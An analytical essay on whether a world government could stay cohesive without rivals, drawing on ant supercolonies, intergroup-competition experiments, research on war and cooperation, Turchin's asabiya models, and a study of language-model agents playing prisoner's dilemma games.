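Among Bostrom's examples, a supercolony most resembles the moral code whose followers treat one another better than outsiders. A shared odour has a similar effect on ants and needs no central institution. But nothing coordinates the ants in Spain with those in Italy, so a supercolony is not an agent that makes decisions. It also has no leaders for a rival to discipline. We can therefore use ants to test the claim that groups need filtering, but we can learn little from them about the fears of citizens or the restraint of rulers.

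Supercolonies are an incomplete test even of filtering, because they still compete with other species and often with one another. Where there is only one supercolony, other species can eliminate its weakest nests, so that stronger ones take their place. A singleton would have no rivals, so it would need its own way to replace its weakest parts with stronger ones.

Ants are a more favourable case than many possible singletons because most workers are sterile. A worker that shirks has no offspring to inherit the habit, so cheating has to spread through queens or through larvae that become queens. In a world government, cheating could spread directly among the people who do the work, because they can also choose their successors, and a corrupt official can promote other corrupt officials.

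A singleton might have better policing than an ant supercolony, however. Moffett explains that if a mutation changes a queen's odour, her colony mates quickly kill her and her offspring. This keeps the supercolony from splitting, but it wouldn't stop a queen that smells right and lays only queens, because the ants have no way to check what offspring she produces. A government in the ants' position could count how many workers each queen produced.

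Inferences from a century of ant history also depend on generation time. If traits pass only from parents to children, 100 human generations of 25 years each would take 2,500 years. A human singleton that decayed no faster per generation than the ants have would therefore outlast every known state. If a singleton's parts copied themselves every day, 100 generations would take only 100 days.

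## Do outside threats make people cooperate?

Ants can't fear losing a war, so evidence about how groups respond to threats has to come from people. William Graham Sumner wrote in *Folkways* (1906) that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside." If he was right, a singleton would lose a source of cohesion once it had no enemies left.

Later sociologists accepted the principle only with conditions. Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that an outside conflict unites a group only if its members already have some solidarity and see the threat as aimed at all of them. Otherwise the conflict may break the group apart. Arthur Stein, who reviewed the research in 1976, added that members must think cooperation could help. Villagers who expect a flood may build a wall together if they think it could hold back the water, but otherwise each family is more likely to pack up and leave on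 its own.

Coser's first condition poses a problem for the argument against singletons. If an outside threat unites only groups that already have some solidarity, that solidarity has another source and need not disappear when the threat does.

### Competition for a prize

Much of the experimental evidence is about groups that compete for a reward. In the most famous study, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, most of them aged eleven, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954. The boys arrived in two groups that did not know about each other. About a week later, the staff announced a tournament with medals and pocketknives for the winners. The groups soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. By the end of the tournament, over 90% of the friends the boys chose were from their own group.

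The staff then arranged problems that affected everyone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. After the boys had worked on these together, the share of friends they chose from outside their own group rose from about 7% to 36% in one group and to 23% in the other.

It is hard to tell how much the rivalry added to the solidarity within each group. Both groups had chosen names and leaders before the tournament, and the study had no comparison group without a rival. The staff also worked hard to provoke hostility. At a similar camp the year before, the boys had made friends before the staff divided them, and they refused to turn on one another, so Sherif abandoned the study. Repairing the water supply is at least as relevant to a singleton as the tournament, because it brought the boys together without a common enemy.

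*Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (Erev, Bornstein and Galili, 1993) compared ways of paying people to pick oranges in groups of four. When the four shared the pay equally, they picked about 30% less than when each was paid for their own oranges. Splitting the four into two competing pairs eliminated the loss. *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) reviews this kind of work and concludes that competition increases cooperation at least partly by motivating people to try harder, apart from its effect on their pay.

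An outside threat can make people cooperate through its effect on their pay alone, as *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) shows. In the experiment, 192 students in Finland played in anonymous groups of four. Each round, every player received 20 units of money and could give any amount to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a player who gave one unit got half a unit back. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 40 units, compared with 20 if nobody gave, but a player could earn even more by holding back while the others gave.

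In the competitive version, a computer paired groups at random after they had divided the pot. The richer group of each pair gained twice the difference between their totals, and the poorer group lost the same amount. Giving one unit raised a group's total by one, which was worth two units in the contest, or half a unit per member. The private return on giving one unit was therefore

−1 + 2/4 + 2/4 = 0

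so generosity no longer cost the giver anything.

Players earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with competition and 251 without it. These earnings imply that players gave about two-thirds of their money with competition and about a quarter without it, because each unit given adds one unit to the group's total and gains and losses in the contests cancel out. Giving fell from round to round without competition but stayed nearly constant with it. With competition, players also reported 14 points more anger, on a 100-point scale, at members who gave less than they did, even though the groups changed every round and nobody could punish anyone.

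*Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* compares the rules of several similar experiments. Some gave a single prize to the best group, some gave prizes of different sizes, and one let every group share first place if they all did equally well. Contributions rose in all of them. *Between-group competition elicits within-group cooperation in children* reports the same effect in children.

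But a trust game between acquaintances suggests a weaker effect. One player handed money to another, who decided how much to return. According to the figures in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, players returned about 40% without any competition, 30% when they competed with members of their own group, and 37% when their group competed with others. Competition between groups seems to have undone the drop caused by competition within them, but not to have raised returns above the level without competition. The phases always came in the same order, however, so practice or boredom may have affected the results.

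### Doing without the rival

A rival may be unnecessary even where competition increases cooperation. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, by Jordan, Jordan and Rand, reports an experiment which found, in the words of the paper's title, that "non-competitive thresholds are as effective as competition between groups" (discussed in a commentary by Majolo and Romero, 2018). A threshold here is a target that a group has to reach, whatever other groups do.

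A variation on the Finnish game shows why a target might sustain cooperation without a rival group. Suppose each of the four members receives a bonus of 20 units if the group gives at least 60 in total. If the other three give 15 each, the fourth member can secure the bonus by also giving 15. Giving 15 costs the member 7.5 units after the pot is divided, so the bonus leaves a net gain of 12.5. But if the other three give nothing, the fourth can't reach 60 alone and does best by giving nothing too. A target can thus keep an already cooperative group cooperating, but may not restart cooperation in a group that has stopped.

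A singleton could set targets for its provinces and pay for the bonuses out of taxes. Physical conditions also set some targets, since a sea wall half the necessary height protects nobody. If thresholds work as well as rivals, the Finnish result only weakly supports the claim that nothing can replace competition. It would mainly show that people give more when giving is no longer a sacrifice, and a good tax inspectorate can also remove the sacrifice.

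Competition in which the losers disappear is closer to the struggles between states that the argument is about. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) made the lowest-earning groups "extinct", so their members could no longer play. Contributions were very high. The researchers designed the game to study selection between groups, but players who understood the rule had a reason to give more before any group disappeared. The high contributions could therefore come from players responding to the threat as well as from filtering out the low-earning groups.

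Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, found that people became more trusting of others when their firms faced more competition, when competition increased in their state, or when they moved to a more competitive industry. In a laboratory version, a group received its share of the common pot only if it contributed at least as much as another group. This made giving riskier, because a generous group could end up with nothing, yet players gave more and later expressed more trust in people generally.

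Expressing trust is easier than cooperating, since someone can tell a survey that most people are trustworthy without giving anything up. Still, several kinds of data agree, which makes a coincidence less likely. The finding is fairly good news for a singleton. If competition between firms makes workers more trusting, that source of trust could outlast rivalry between states, because firms could go on competing under a world government.

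### Fear and violence

A prize gives people something to gain by cooperating. Fear of attack may work differently, by changing how people feel about one another or whom they count as their own. Rewards are also divided less fairly in war than in the laboratory. According to the study of children, everyone who fights in a war may share the losses, but leaders often take most of the gains. If people cooperate in wars anyway, equal shares of a prize can't be the reason.

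Researchers can't randomly assign people to wars, so they compare people who suffered more violence with people from similar places who suffered less. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 16 such studies, from countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Nepal and Georgia. On an index combining all the measures of cooperative behaviour, people exposed to violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, this moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

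The effect of exposure to violence was larger in games where people decided how to treat members of their own village or group. It was about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a median person to the 60th percentile. The effect on how people treated outsiders was only 0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Exposure to violence had essentially no effect on how much people said they trusted others, whereas competition between firms did affect trust in the study by Francois and colleagues.

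Sierra Leone, for example, had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. In a survey of more than 10,000 households a few years later, 44% of respondents said that a member of their household had been killed. People from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. In a separate experiment eight years after the war, people who had directly experienced violence were 23 points less likely to act selfishly towards others from their village, but no less likely to act selfishly towards people from a distant village. Young street footballers who had seen more violence were more generous to their teammates and also received more yellow and red cards.

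The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that attackers had targeted people who were already more cooperative, such as village leaders. For example, some looked only at victims who had been too young to be leaders. Bauer and colleagues think the consistency of the results makes a causal effect more likely, but accept that none of the methods can fully exclude this bias.

People may not need an enemy group to cooperate more. Bauer and colleagues compared the war studies with a large study of crime victims in many countries and found effects of about the same size. Some of the crimes may have involved gangs or ethnic conflict, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out rivalry between groups. But if being robbed makes people join local associations as much as being attacked by rebels does, the common cause could be suffering or a need for help rather than rivalry. Both would still exist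 after a singleton's last rival was gone.

### When threats divide

The violence in most of these studies came from outside the community. Tajikistan's civil war of the 1990s was different, since neighbours often fought neighbours. Thirteen years later, people who had experienced more violence trusted others from their own village less. Trust fell most where supporters of opposing sides lived close together. Those who had experienced more violence did join more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom to meet there, whereas the experimenters had matched them with villagers at random.

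Coser's conditions predict this result, because the threat in Tajikistan neither came from outside the village nor affected everyone in it equally. But they also make Sumner's principle harder to refute, because a defender can explain any group that turns on itself by saying that some condition was not met. To test the principle, a researcher would have to measure solidarity before the threat arrives and predict which groups will unite.

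War can also bring people closer to their neighbours without making them trust their government. A survey of nearly 40,000 people in 35 countries, most of them in central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, found that those whose families had suffered in wars took part in more community groups but trusted central institutions less. A world government would need people to be loyal to it as well as to their neighbours, and strong local ties might even help a province resist it.

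A majority may also unite against a minority that it associates with the enemy. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. The threat was real and the country was unusually united in other respects, but it achieved part of that unity by mistreating people inside it. A singleton could have scapegoats even without enemies, since leaders can accuse people of serving a threat that doesn't exist.

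Even a foreign threat to a whole country may not overcome existing divisions. Some scholars blame the growing hostility between American political parties on the collapse of the Soviet Union. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, points out that other changes happened around the same time, including the movement of southern states to the Republican Party and the rise of partisan media. She therefore looked for the effects of particular threats.

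Myrick used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap in presidential approval between the president's party and the other party. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during international crises. Elections widened it by a larger amount. Members of Congress from different parties once spoke more alike about a foreign adversary during a crisis with that country. This pattern later disappeared, and the evidence for it comes largely from a few crises before 1940.

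She also ran an experiment with 2,500 American adults in 2019. Most of them read a report on security threats from China, while a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat did not make Republicans and Democrats dislike each other less. The parties' views of China moved closer together when the report came from nonpartisan experts, but moved apart when it came with a cue from a party politician.

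Yeung and Xu, in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, ran a similar experiment, varying whether the warning about China came from the Biden or the Trump administration. Supporters of both parties favoured an assertive foreign policy more after the warning, whichever administration it came from. This contradicts Myrick's finding that partisan messengers drive the parties apart. But both parties moved by about the same amount, so the gap between them did not shrink. Their feelings about each other again did not measurably change.

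These experiments tested the effect of reading a short text about a threat that most Americans had already heard of, so they provide little evidence about the effect of an invasion. But in both experiments, awareness of a powerful rival was not enough to reconcile people who already disliked each other. A singleton might therefore lose less unity after such a rival disappeared than Sumner's principle suggests.

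### After the threat ends

The argument against singletons depends less on whether threats increase cooperation than on how fast cooperation falls when the threats stop and, above all, on the level where it settles. If threats raise cooperation from an adequate level to a high one, a singleton can lose the increase and still hold together.

Myrick's polls give the best measure of how quickly the effect fades. By the next survey, usually a week or two after a crisis, the effect on the gap between the parties had halved and was no longer statistically significant. If it kept halving every two weeks, about 6% of it would remain after two months. In crises that had turned violent, most of the effect remained at the next survey, though that estimate is imprecise. The polls don't show whether people would keep making sacrifices after a rival disappeared, because approving of a president requires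 no sacrifice and the foreign adversary usually remains after a crisis ends peacefully.

An Israeli study that Bauer and colleagues describe comes closer to measuring cooperation. Ayelet Gneezy and Daniel Fessler had senior citizens play games about sharing money before, during and after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. During the war, players were more willing to reward cooperation and to give up money to punish unfair behaviour. This willingness declined afterwards. The study had only 50 participants. It also had no comparison group outside the war, so something else that changed in those months could explain the result. Nor does it show how people behave when they have no enemies left, because Hezbollah survived and Israelis would have known that their country still had enemies.

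Studies of war victims seem to suggest the opposite. Bauer and colleagues looked at studies carried out between six months and 13 years after the fighting, and found no sign that the effect of violence on cooperation shrinks with time. In Sierra Leone, the effect was strongest in people who had been children or adolescents during the war. Someone who learned to help their neighbours at ten could still be doing so at 70, so a singleton could stay cohesive for two generations after its last war.

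These studies don't show that cooperation across a whole village lasts after a war, because they compare people who suffered more with people who suffered less. Suppose that during a war, victims of violence contribute 60% of what they can to their village and everyone else contributes 50%. After the war, the figures fall to 40% and 30%. The victims still contribute ten points more, so a study that measured only this difference would find that the effect had fully persisted, even though cooperation had fallen by 20 points across the village.

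The same comparison can also miss a lasting improvement. Bauer and colleagues suggest that if enough people become more cooperative at once, the whole community may settle into better habits. Victims would then no longer differ from everyone else, who would have become just as cooperative. Bauer and colleagues say their data can't show what war does to a society as a whole, so they can't show what peace does either.

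In half of Puurtinen and Mappes's sessions, players had ten rounds with competition and then ten without it. The first few rounds after competition ended could show how quickly giving falls when rivals disappear. But the published results average these sessions with those run in the opposite order, and don't report the size or speed of that fall.

Without competition, players gave about a quarter of their money on average, and less as the game went on. This is probably close to the lowest that cooperation would fall without rivals, because the experimenters deliberately removed almost everything else that helps people cooperate. Players couldn't talk, build a reputation, punish anyone or stay with the same group. A world government could have courts, newspapers and neighbours who remember one another, so its members might settle at a much higher level of cooperation.

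None of these studies measures how much the members of a group keep giving up for one another after their last rival has gone for good. Laboratory games end after an hour or two, and every country in the surveys still had possible enemies. The evidence suggests that the extra unity a crisis brings fades quickly. But the argument depends on how much cooperation would remain after decades of safety, and these studies provide very little evidence about that.

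### Teams of language models

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models, programs trained on huge amounts of mostly human text. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory that Charles Efferson and colleagues proposed for humans. The theory is that repeated dealings and competition between groups reliably sustain cooperation only when combined.

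Tonini and Galke had six copies of the same model play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The prompts called the choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which was nicer. In one condition, every agent played every other and tried to maximize its own score. In another, two teams of three played only against each other, and each agent tried to maximize its team's score. In the combined condition, the agents were on teams but every agent played every other, including teammates, and they were told to pursue a high score for themselves and their team.

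The researchers ran each condition five times with each of three small, openly available models. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Repeated play only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the models cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with their own teammates. Cogito cooperated most under team rivalry alone. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it was not playing strategically.

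The results for the first two models may have little to do with rivalry. When teammates play each other, the team gets 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that wants its team to score highly should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even if there are no other teams. The prompt in the combined condition gave agents the goal of a high team score. The condition with only team rivalry had no matches between teammates, so it could not show whether rivalry made teammates cooperate with each other.

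The same problem affects the finding that Tonini and Galke consider most interesting. In the first round of each match, agents did not know whom they were facing, yet Qwen3 cooperated 39% of the time in the combined condition, compared with 27% in repeated play and 26% in team rivalry alone. Phi-4 showed a similar rise. But two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates in the combined condition, and none were under team rivalry alone, so an agent with a team goal had more reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent in the combined condition.

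To test whether a rival affects cooperation, researchers would need a condition in which agents share a team goal but have no opposing team. They could also remove the rival team halfway through a tournament and see whether the remaining agents cooperated less. Nobody can run these experiments on nations, but they would be cheap and easy to repeat with language models.

Such an experiment could show whether models have picked up Sumner's principle from human writing, which is full of stories about people who unite against an enemy and quarrel after defeating it. A model that imitates these stories might cooperate less once its prompt says the enemy is gone, even though it has never been afraid of anything. The models in the experiment did not change during play, and their only memory was in their prompts, so removing the rival from the prompt could remove its effect in the next round. A system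 that kept learning from experience might lose the habit of cooperating more slowly, or not at all. Developers could also train it to cooperate whether or not it has rivals.

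## Turchin's account of how empires gain and lose cohesion

Experiments can't run for centuries, but the history of empires might show how cohesion changes over that time. The North African scholar Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) thought it followed a cycle. In the *Muqaddimah*, he attributed the success of dynasties to asabiya, the solidarity that makes members of a group willing to fight for one another. Desert tribes have strong asabiya because they must defend themselves. When a tribe conquers a rich city and founds a dynasty, the founders' descendants get used to luxury and hire soldiers instead of fighting alongside their kin. After about three generations, or 120 years, a new tribe arrives from the desert and replaces them.

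In this account, luxury weakens the dynasty and a rival only completes its fall. Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, gives rivals a larger role. In *Historical Dynamics* (2003), he argues that groups gain asabiya under pressure from very different peoples and lose it without that pressure.

### Frontiers between civilizations

Turchin uses the term "metaethnic communities" for the broadest groupings of peoples, such as the Islamic world or the nomads of the Eurasian steppe. A metaethnic frontier is a zone where two of these communities meet and fight. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) explains why wars there are so intense. When farming villages that share a language fight each other, the battle often ends after the first death or injury, but people who regard their enemies as less than human may wipe out whole villages.

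Such wars could raise asabiya through filtering or through threat response. Arnold Kling, reviewing Turchin's *War and Peace and War* for the economics website Econlib, mentions Turchin's example of European settlers in North America, who felt like kin despite coming from different countries when they faced Native Americans. Neither mechanism operates far from a frontier, so Turchin expects asabiya to decline there.

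Filtering is slow and threat response is fast, so it matters which of them produces most of an empire's cohesion. European history suggests that filtering does. Turchin and Gavrilets report that peoples spent three centuries or more on a frontier before a new expansionist state arose among them, and they infer that some slow evolutionary mechanism was involved.

### The rise and collapse of one state

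*Historical Dynamics* contains a simple model of how a state's size affects its asabiya. Khan, in *Historical Dynamics & contingent conditions of religion*, reproduces its two equations:

dA/dt = c₀AS(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r₀(1 − A/2b)S(1 − S)

A is the state's area and S is its average asabiya, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the first equation, c₀ measures how well the state turns its resources into power, h is the distance over which it can project that power, and a is the constant pressure from outsiders. In the second, r₀ is the rate at which asabiya grows at the frontier, and b is the width of the zone behind the frontier in which it grows.

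The factor (1 − A/2b) comes from averaging the growth rate of asabiya over the whole state, treated as a strip of land that stretches a distance A inland from its frontier. If the rate falls in a straight line from r₀ at the frontier to zero at distance b, and is negative beyond that, its average over the strip is r₀(1 − A/2b). Asabiya therefore rises while the state extends less than 2b inland and falls once it extends further.

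The table shows how one state changes at each step of the equations, using the illustrative values h = 10, b = 2, c₀ = 1, r₀ = 0.4 and a = 0.5.

| Step | Area | Average asabiya | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | The state barely withstands outside pressure |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.83 | Expansion speeds up as asabiya rises |
| 7 | 5.5 | 0.88 | The state has outgrown 2b, and asabiya peaks |
| 11 | 9.2 | 0.68 | Expansion stops near the limit of the state's reach |
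| 16 | 8.5 | 0.13 | Asabiya has collapsed, but most of the territory remains |
| 27 | 3.6 | 0.01 | The state is small enough for asabiya to recover, but too slowly to save it |
| 35 | 0 | – | Outsiders have taken everything |

The state keeps expanding after its asabiya has begun to fall, because it is still cohesive enough to win. By step 16 it has lost 86% of its peak asabiya but only 8% of its peak area, so size is a poor guide to cohesion. A state that could not project its power as far would be safer. For example, if h were 3 and the state began with an area of 2, it would settle at an area of about 2.4 and keep its asabiya near the maximum.

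For a singleton, we need to know what happens as the share of territory near a frontier goes to zero. If f is the share of the strip that lies in the frontier zone, then f = b/A, and the average growth factor becomes

1 − 1/(2f)

The factor is zero when half the territory is near the frontier and −4 when a tenth is. As f approaches zero, the factor falls without limit, because the equations assume that asabiya declines faster the farther a place is from the frontier. There is no reason in the equations for a village 5,000 km from the enemy to lose its solidarity faster than one 2,000 km away.

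But a singleton also has no outsiders pressing on it, so a is zero. The first equation then has no negative term as long as A is below h, so the state never loses territory, however low its asabiya falls. In this model, states shrink only because outsiders take their land. The equations predict that a singleton would lose its asabiya, but not that it would break up.

### An empire that fills the map

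Turchin also built a simulation in which empires can dissolve from within. *Model 12*, an online tutorial on models of cultural evolution, rebuilds it on a grid of 21 by 21 regions. In each generation, a region that borders a different empire or unclaimed land gains 0.2S(1 − S) asabiya, where S is its current level, and all other regions lose a tenth of theirs. Regions then attack their neighbours. A region's power is its empire's size multiplied by the empire's average asabiya, and it declines with distance from the empire's centre. Any empire whose average asabiya drops below 0.003 dissolves.

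With the standard settings, empires keep rising and falling. When power declines more slowly with distance, the first empire fills the whole grid. It then has no frontiers, so its asabiya decays until it dissolves, and no new empire ever forms.

This is the closest thing to a singleton in Turchin's models, and its collapse follows partly from the assumption that asabiya in secure regions decays all the way to zero. If every region of the lone empire began with perfect asabiya, the average would take 56 generations to fall below 0.003. If asabiya stopped falling at 0.1, the empire would never dissolve. When *Model 12* switches off both the asabiya gains on frontiers and the losses elsewhere, one empire grows to about 92% of the grid and stays there.

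The other assumption is the threshold. If an empire's borders stay put, asabiya rises towards 1 in its frontier regions and falls towards 0 in its interior regions, so its average asabiya approaches the share of its regions on the frontier. An empire with only 5% of its regions on a frontier would settle at about 0.05, more than 16 times the threshold. It would still be easier to conquer because of its low asabiya, but it would not dissolve by itself. With a threshold of 0.3, the same empire would dissolve, and a lone empire with perfect asabiya would last only 12 generations.

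In the model, no successor appears after the lone empire dissolves because unclaimed regions don't count as foreign to one another. Real fragments of a world state would have borders and might fight over them. But if centuries of unity had made their cultures alike, Turchin's theory suggests that they would regain asabiya slowly, since he expects it to grow most strongly where very different peoples meet.

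Turchin warned against accepting a theory because its simulated empires look realistic, since quite different theories could produce the same pattern. According to *Model 12*, he therefore tested his theory's predictions against European history.

### Where large empires began

To test his theory in Europe, Turchin used differences such as religion and language to classify regions by whether they had been on a metaethnic frontier during the first two millennia CE. His web page *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory* shows the maps. He then checked which regions gave rise to states larger than 100,000 km². Robin Hanson reports in *Cycles of War & Empire* that large states arose in 33 of 43 cases with a frontier and 4 of 57 without one. If frontiers made no difference, we would expect large states in about 16 and 21 cases, respectively.

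That is a large difference, and counting the places where no empire arose makes the test much stronger than a list of examples. But the cases are not independent. Turchin and Gavrilets describe how the Franks united on the Roman frontier and built an empire, and how France, Castile, Prussia and Austria later grew on that empire's frontiers. People living next to an empire can also copy its weapons and administration, which might help them build a state even if their solidarity never changed.

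In *A theory for formation of large empires*, Turchin (2009) proposes a mirror-empires model, in which nomads and farmers on either side of a frontier pushed each other to unite. When nomads raided farming states, those states gained by combining their armies. Larger farming states were harder to raid, so the nomads had to combine as well, which pushed the farmers to unite further. The model predicts that large empires cluster near the steppe. Of 65 empires that controlled at least a million square kilometres before 1800, over 90% arose within or next to the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi.

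China fits the model especially well. Turchin and Gavrilets count 14 unifications of the country, 13 of which began in the north, near the nomads. Egypt provides a rough test of what happens when a frontier disappears. Native dynasties united it four times from the south, which then bordered grassland where herding peoples lived. Towards the end of the first millennium BCE the grassland became desert, and no native dynasty united Egypt again. But foreign rulers held the country after that, and they had their own reasons to prevent a native dynasty from forming.

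Large empires might also have formed near the steppe because it had horses and open ground for armies to cross. And a list of only successful empires can't show how many places near the steppe produced none.

All these tests are about where empires begin. None checks whether asabiya fell in the secure interior of an empire, or whether it fell faster in empires whose enemies were further away. The evidence that rivals help create cohesion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that cohesion fades without them.

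### Simulations and statistics on warfare

Turchin and Gavrilets later used a simulation to study whether warfare explains the size of states more generally. In the simulation, villages pay tribute to chief villages. Each year, a chief village may attack its weakest neighbour, and the villages directly below a chief village may secede if they calculate that they could defeat it. When war was rare, the villages alternated between independence and small chiefdoms with two or three levels. Frequent war produced states with six or more levels that covered much of the map.

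Those large states also sometimes split, so rivalry made them bigger without making them stable. Villages in this simulation have no asabiya, and whether they secede depends only on relative strength. A state that covered the whole map would last as long as its centre could defeat any rebel.

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated the rise of large states on a realistic map of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They assumed that competition between societies, mainly war, drives the evolution of costly institutions that keep large groups from splitting. The intensity of war depended on the terrain and on the spread of military technologies such as chariots and cavalry. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. According to Discover magazine, only four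 of the model's 12 parameters had large effects.

Without the spread of military technology, the simulation accounted for only 16%. This is good evidence that military technology mattered, but it doesn't show that it worked by making people cooperate. Cavalry also lets an army conquer and control more land, even if the soldiers care only about their pay.

In 2022, Turchin and colleagues published statistical tests based on Seshat, a databank of historical societies. Turchin has compared warfare's influence on government institutions with that of population, territory, social stratification, information systems and agriculture. In an article for the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where he works, he says the 2022 results pointed to cultural multilevel selection as the major driver of the growth in the scale of societies. This theory applies the Price equation's distinction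 between selection within and between groups to customs and institutions. Turchin acknowledges that the theory is still controversial.

Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) extends these tests. According to Galor's *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* (2026), they examine whether periods of more intense conflict are followed by larger territories, more centralized states and larger surpluses. A singleton would already have reached the largest possible scale on its planet, so the more relevant test would be whether institutions shrank or decayed after conflict ended.

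### Population, elites and regression to the mean

Turchin attributes some decline to what he calls secular cycles, a theory separate from his account of lost frontiers. In these cycles, peace brings prosperity and the population grows until land is scarce. Wages fall and rents rise, which at first enriches the elite. The elite then grows too large for the number of good positions, and its members compete for state jobs. State finances collapse, factions fight civil wars, and the population falls. With fewer people competing for land and fewer nobles competing for office, order returns and the cycle can start again.

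Turchin estimates that these cycles last roughly 200 to 300 years. Hanson gives figures of eight cycles in 22 centuries for western Europe and eight in 21 centuries for China, which work out to averages of about 275 and 263 years. An empire goes through one to three cycles before another displaces it.

An empire can go through this cycle without losing its rivals. Hanson notes that the amount of foreign war stays about the same throughout a cycle, although success in war falls. If an empire's enemies are just as active while its elite is losing cohesion, a lack of enemies can't explain that loss.

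After each civil war, asabiya rises again but doesn't return to the level at which the empire began, so it declines slowly from one cycle to the next. As Kling describes it, Turchin's explanation is that a successful empire pushes its frontier away from its core, so people in the core no longer feel threatened. This would explain part of the decline, but nobody has measured how much.

The two theories also overlap. *Model 12* points out that the simulation assumes asabiya declines in secure regions without explaining why, and that Turchin elsewhere blames the surplus of elites. If he is right, security causes decline only indirectly, by letting the elite grow until its members fight one another. A singleton could then keep its asabiya without enemies if it prevented too many people from competing for too few positions. It might not face the population problem at all. Turchin cautions that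 modern economies may not follow the agrarian pattern, since an acre of farmland now yields more than ten times what it did in the Middle Ages.

Hanson proposes an even simpler explanation for the slow decline. Founders of empires have exceptional asabiya, so we should expect their successors to have less. Suppose that 100 tribes have an average asabiya of 50 on some scale, and the tribe with a score of 90 conquers the rest. If asabiya changes over time for many unrelated reasons, the winner's score will probably drift back towards 50, even if its enemies are as close as ever.

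A commenter objected that this explains why cohesion falls but not why it rises again. Hanson had already suggested that civil wars may favour more cohesive factions, and that people may cooperate more during and after a big war. Neither effect requires an outside rival, although a civil war might end a singleton before it could strengthen it.

If Hanson is right, the asabiya of a lone empire would fall to an ordinary level rather than to zero. That might be enough, since ordinary states collect taxes and suppress most rebellions. But the estimate of an ordinary level comes from societies that had rivals, so it could be too high for a society without any. We could test his explanation by comparing empires that lost their dangerous frontiers with empires that kept them. Turchin's theory predicts that asabiya falls further in the first group, whereas Hanson's predicts a similar fall in both.

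### Measuring asabiya and choosing cases

That comparison would require a measure of asabiya. Kling objects that if asabiya is supposed to predict who wins a conflict, we can't measure it by counting victories. Turchin's European test avoids this circularity by using a region's location in place of its asabiya. But this means the test doesn't measure asabiya, and it would have given the same result if frontiers had built states in some way that didn't involve asabiya.

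Direct evidence may exist for some empires. Hanson lists crime, duels, misuse of state revenue and mistreatment of subordinates among the signs of declining cohesion that appear late in a cycle. Historians could also compare desertion or unpaid taxes in frontier and interior provinces of the same empire. Turchin replies in *What is society?* (2026) that flexible, operational definitions are the most useful while a science is still developing, because researchers can use them to build and test models. This seems reasonable for a term like "society", but it doesn't supply the missing measurements of asabiya.

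Galor similarly complains that *The Great Holocene Transformation* doesn't measure cooperation directly, only results such as territory and centralization. A conqueror can enlarge a state by terrorizing its inhabitants, and this might appear in the data as successful cooperation.

He also objects to the choice of cases. Historical records mostly describe societies that survived, so a sample will contain too few societies that conflict destroyed. Suppose war unites ten societies and shatters ten others, and the shattered ones leave almost no records. A historian would find ten societies that fought and grew stronger, and might conclude that war nearly always unites people.

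Galor's third objection is that cooperative societies may be more likely to go to war because they can raise armies more easily. Checking whether war came before growth doesn't solve this problem, since a society that was cooperative a century ago is probably still cooperative. He thinks conflict strengthened cooperation where people were already disposed to cooperate and tended to break societies apart where they were not. This resembles Coser's condition about prior solidarity, but Galor also thinks the disposition arose from the way people adapted to their environment, long before states went to war.

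Many historians doubt that formal theories of history are worthwhile. Turchin (2011), in *Toward Cliodynamics*, answers that a theory can make scientific predictions about what researchers will find in historical data, as well as about the future, and that they can reject it if they find something else. That is a good answer to the claim that a science of history is impossible, and the European test shows how such a science can work. Turchin's argument doesn't answer Galor, who accepts the method but thinks the data cannot show which way the causation runs. He says that finding out would take a natural experiment in which societies faced conflict for reasons unrelated to how cooperative they were.

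### A state that unites the world

Turchin and Gavrilets end their 2009 paper by asking whether states will keep growing until one covers the Earth. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro had extrapolated from the growth of the largest states and suggested this could happen by about 2300. Turchin and Gavrilets doubt this, because states have always grown in opposition to other states, and a world state would have no outside threat to unite it. They predict that if one did arise, it "would rapidly fission into multiple parts."

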